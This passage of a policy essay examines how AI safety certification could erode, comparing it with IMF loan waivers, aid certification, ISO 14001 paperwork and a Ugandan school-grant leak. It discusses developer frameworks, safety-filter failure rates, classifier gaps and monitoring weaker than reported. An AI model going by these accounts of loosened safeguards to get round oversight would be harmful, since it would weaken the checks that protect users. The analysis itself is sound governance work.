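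A lender therefore needs a way to excuse a government that has had bad luck. The IMF's Executive Board can waive a missed condition and release the money anyway. According to *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002), an IMF staff paper, older guidance had reserved waivers for minor deviations that were temporary or reversible. But in a preliminary staff study of waivers over the previous decade, 80% to 85% had causes other than minor or technical faults or outside events. Most seemed to result from the government's own policy choices.

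The Board waived almost 45% of structural conditions, such as privatising a company or reforming a tax, in 1995, and about 25% to 30% in the following years. It waived only around 5% to 10% of numerical targets, partly because the IMF often sets those with a margin for error.

When waivers are frequent enough to be expected, a government has less reason to resist a condition it cannot meet, and IMF staff have less reason to leave it out. The next programme may then be less realistic, so the government misses more of its conditions and the Board has to grant more waivers to keep the programme going. The IMF's own staff described this danger but could not establish how common it was.

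Waivers can also rescue a worthwhile programme. Korea received waivers for 25% of its structural conditions and Bulgaria for 60%, and both programmes turned out well after shaky starts. Korea eventually carried out every measure the IMF's Board had waived. In a 2005 review, the IMF reported that waiver rates for structural conditions had not fallen since it reformed its guidelines, but that governments were carrying out more of the waived measures. A waiver that gives a developer two more months to repair a filter may therefore do little damage if the developer then repairs it.

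### When there are too many conditions

The IMF set 117 conditions on one loan to Indonesia. The IMF's official historian later said that nobody had expected the country to meet them all. Even if Indonesia had a 98% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have had only about a 9% chance of meeting all 117.

Reinsberg and colleagues explain how such lists grow. The IMF department that knows the country drafts the programme. Other departments, each responsible for a subject such as overall lending policy, then add the conditions they care about. A former head of an IMF mission told the researchers that staff avoid taking disagreements to senior management because doing so hurts their reputation. The easiest way to settle a dispute over a condition is therefore to include it.

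Programmes with more conditions failed more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions raised the likelihood of a permanent interruption by at least 2.4%, or by at least 11.5% when the researchers used a statistical method designed to separate cause from coincidence. The larger figure depends on assumptions the researchers could only partly test.

The same problem would weaken an AI certificate even if officials never granted a formal waiver. If a developer has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions, it has an 88% chance of missing at least one. A certifier cannot refuse almost every developer, so it will excuse some failures, and developers will have to guess which ones matter. Illinois's auditors will judge only whether a company has "substantially" complied, so they can ignore trivial faults, but a company cannot be sure in advance which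 faults they will consider trivial.

A legislature could name three or four conditions that always lead to refusal, and attach smaller penalties to the rest. Keeping the list short would take discipline. The IMF introduced guidelines in 2002 to limit its loan conditions to critical ones, but its Independent Evaluation Office later found no marked decline in their number. The office attributed this to the discretion the guidelines allowed and a lack of clear guidance from management and the Board.

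### When the standard moves to fit the conduct

An official who wants to approve a doubtful case can avoid a waiver by reading the condition generously. The next official compares a slightly worse case with that decision instead of the original text, and after several rounds the condition no longer excludes much. The IMF admitted that its guidance on waivers and some other matters had come to be interpreted "so loosely as to have lost much of its force". American presidents similarly kept certifying Pakistan by reading the condition narrowly.

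OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex involved a reading of this sort. After the launch, the company explained that a safeguard applied only in combination with a second capability. Developers can also change the text of their frameworks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI cut the original four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to High and Critical. The commentary concedes that this arguably lost little, because the dropped levels never blocked a release. It is more critical of the removal of "unknown unknowns", because a company that waits until it can name a threat will revise its framework too late.

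A company can fit a standard to its own conduct even more easily when the standard has gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on that version, objected that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it already had Astra, which turned out to be Critical, so it almost certainly knew which rules would be convenient.

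OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own risk management. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. This is sensible, since the law sets some definitions and research may suggest better ones, but a certificate would have to state which document it covered.

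#### Safeguards that depend on a rival

All three leading developers have tied some of their commitments to what their rivals do, and OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed.

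These limits rule out a quiet or careless change, but they still allow a large one. Suppose OpenAI's filter fails once in 10,000 attempts and a rival's fails once in 100. OpenAI could let its filter fail once in 200 attempts, 50 times as often as before, and still be twice as protective as the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would keep using the rival's model.

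If the rival then repaired its filter, the attackers would move to OpenAI's model. OpenAI's loosened filter would let through an average of five in every 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.1 for the old one. Because OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival, it should then tighten its filter again, but the announcement sets no date for checking.

The clause has a reasonable purpose, since a developer that refuses harmless requests in order to guard a capability available elsewhere may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if a certificate only requires a developer to follow its own framework, as the Illinois audit does, the clause lets the least careful rival influence the standard for everyone else. A certifier could accept the exemption for one certification period and require the developer to prove at the next renewal that the rival's model still lacks safeguards.

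### Finding another supporter

A government loses less by refusing a lender's conditions if someone else will lend to it. Newer donors often lend without asking for policy changes, so a government that has offended the World Bank may be able to replace some of the money. Sometimes the lender that stopped paying later lends again. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, note that countries routinely fail to carry out IMF reforms and then frequently return to the IMF for a new programme.

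The supporter may also live in the decider's own country. Svensson observes that consultants and suppliers who earn money from aid have direct influence over politicians in the donor country, unlike the poor people the aid is meant to help. An AI developer's customers can play this part, and one Anthropic customer sued to overturn the June suspension. But a business partner does not always take the developer's side, as Amazon showed when it reported the flaw.

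A developer under pressure from one government can turn to another. Before Trahan revised it, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state certification requirements, so a developer facing a strict state certifier would have had good reason to support that text. Even without such a federal law, California's refusal to certify a model would have little effect on a developer that could serve the same customers from elsewhere, unless the state could ban sales to its residents and enforce the ban.

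### When paperwork replaces practice

Certifiers mostly read documents, and writing a procedure usually costs a company less than following it. If the certifier accepts the document, managers will move staff from following procedures to writing them.

ISO 14001 is an international standard for the systems companies use to manage their effect on the environment. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) argue that some firms obtain the certificate to improve their reputation and do not put the standard's requirements into practice. They compared facilities by how thoroughly each had applied the standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that the environmental results of certified firms that had invested little in maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly from those of firms without the standard.

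The standard can still be useful. Aravind and Christmann found that how well a facility implemented it affected the facility's environmental performance, and some other studies have linked such standards to more active environmental management. Better-run firms may both apply the standard more thoroughly and pollute less for other reasons. But a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether a firm uses the system every day or just keeps the documents on file.

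A school grant in Uganda shows how far official records can diverge from what happens. Svensson describes how the ministry paid out the money regularly and the World Bank, working from central accounts, concluded that the programme was reaching poor people. Researchers then surveyed 250 primary schools and found that, on average, only 13% of the grant had reached them between 1991 and 1995. Local officials and politicians had taken most of the rest. This could go undetected without anyone forging the central accounts, because they recorded only the ministry's payments.

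More reporting would not necessarily have helped. Tanzania had to prepare about 2,000 reports a year for its donors, who still thought one ministry was running a large education programme when three were. The World Bank later found that poor countries were putting more effort into completing the strategy documents that gave them access to money than into improving how they governed.

An AI certifier could make the same mistake the World Bank made in Uganda. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from material that was not in the public Risk Report. A certifier with only the public version could have approved monitoring that was worse than the report described.

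### Signs of decline

Outsiders can watch for several changes in a certification scheme, though each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | Officials will sign anything | Developers comply, or make repairs before the date | Re-examine some certified developers |
| More waivers | Officials excuse neglect | The conditions are unrealistic, or a shock hit everyone | Check whether developers later do the waived work |
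| Softer wording | The standard is following the conduct | The old test was a poor measure of danger | Apply the old wording to the current model |
| Slower responses to breaches | Officials are avoiding a decision | The cases have become harder | Time the discovery and the decision separately |

A record with no refusals is easy to misread because it can be about as likely under a scheme that deters breaches as under one whose threat of refusal is empty. Suppose a certifier detects 60% of breaches and has granted all 40 of the applications it received. If the scheme deters nearly everyone, perhaps 1% of applicants break the conditions and the certifier refuses 90% of those it catches. The chance of no refusals in 40 applications is then about 81%. If the threat is empty, perhaps half of applicants break the conditions and the certifier refuses only 1% of those it catches, which makes the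 chance about 89%.

A second examination can quickly distinguish the two schemes. If independent testers who catch every breach examine five certified developers chosen at random, they have about a 2% chance of finding at least one breach in the first scheme and a 97% chance in the second. Developers' behaviour before each certification date also provides evidence, and certifiers who list the repairs made during a review can show that the threat of refusal still leads developers to fix problems.

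Waiver counts can mislead because a change in the rules can remove the need for waivers. The IMF currently requires no waiver when a country misses a structural benchmark, and considers the miss as part of the programme's overall performance. A fall in waivers after such a change would not mean that governments had started to comply. Observers should first count missed conditions, then how many led to a waiver, a penalty or nothing.

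The time from breach to response includes the time taken to notice the breach and the time taken to act on it. In the case of its faulty classifiers, Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, so a slow response would have been a sign of poor monitoring rather than reluctance to act. Fable 5 was suspended less than a day after Amazon's warning. If a certifier took two weeks to decide in the first year of a scheme and five months in the fourth, for breaches of similar difficulty, its officials would probably have lost the will to refuse certification.

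### What might restore the threat

An automatic lapse rule would prevent officials from keeping a model on release by doing nothing, but they could still sign the certificate. Aid to El Salvador would also have stopped without a certificate, so the president certified each time. Certifiers will face more pressure to sign when the automatic result is harsher.

Legislators could relieve that pressure by having one body certify the model and another decide whether its release continues. A certifier who cannot grant waivers and is not responsible for the hospitals that depend on the model can report a breach honestly. If the deciding body still wants the release to continue, it must make that choice openly. The IMF has tried a partial version, in which staff assess compliance and the Executive Board grants waivers. But the staff also recommend the waivers, and a former mission chief told Reinsberg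 and colleagues that the Board closely scrutinises only big programmes. An AI certifier should report the breach and its dangers and leave the deciding body to make any case for a waiver.

Whoever allows a model's release to continue after a missed condition should have to publish their reasons. A useful notice would also name the condition, set an end date and list the repairs required before then. The next certificate would record whether the developer had made them. Officials could withhold details that would help attackers until the developer had repaired the fault.

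There is some evidence from Uganda that publication can help. After the survey of schools, the government began printing the amount and timing of the grants in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could complain if the money did not arrive. By 2001 schools were receiving 80% of what the government owed them on average, and Svensson attributes a significant part of the improvement to the campaign. Parents could easily learn whether their school had received its money. AI users could similarly report that a promised incident notice never appeared, but very few could judge whether a company was guarding its model weights properly.

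Svensson's 1997 paper suggests handing part of an aid budget to an agency that is less moved by poverty, because recipients will believe its threat to stop paying. The equivalent for AI would be a decider that did not use the models and had no duty to promote the industry. It would give less weight to H, which would make it more credible but also more likely to withdraw a useful model over a modest fault. Congress would need to give it milder sanctions to use and let someone publicly overrule it.

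His 2003 paper proposes making recipients compete. A donor would commit a total sum to a group of countries and divide it later based on how each performed. Money withheld from one country would then go to another, so the official would no longer have to choose between paying and leaving the money unspent. The donor could also compare countries hit by the same shock to see which had tried harder.

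A government can ration contracts in this way, but not safety certificates, since every safe model should receive one. Suppose it plans to buy $900 million of AI services from three certified developers. If it reserves $300 million for each and then refuses one, a third of the work goes undone. If it divides the money after each review, the other two can take over that work, so a refusal does the government much less harm. Comparing the three developers would also show that no single company had been unusually careless if a new attack method defeated all their filters.

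Svensson acknowledges that recipients might collude and that agency managers might resist losing their discretion. Collusion would be a greater danger among three developers than among 30 countries. Competing for money could also lead developers to hide their incidents, so the government would have to penalise concealment more heavily than the faults themselves. It would also need a minimum standard, because otherwise it would reward the top-ranked developer even if all three models were unsafe.
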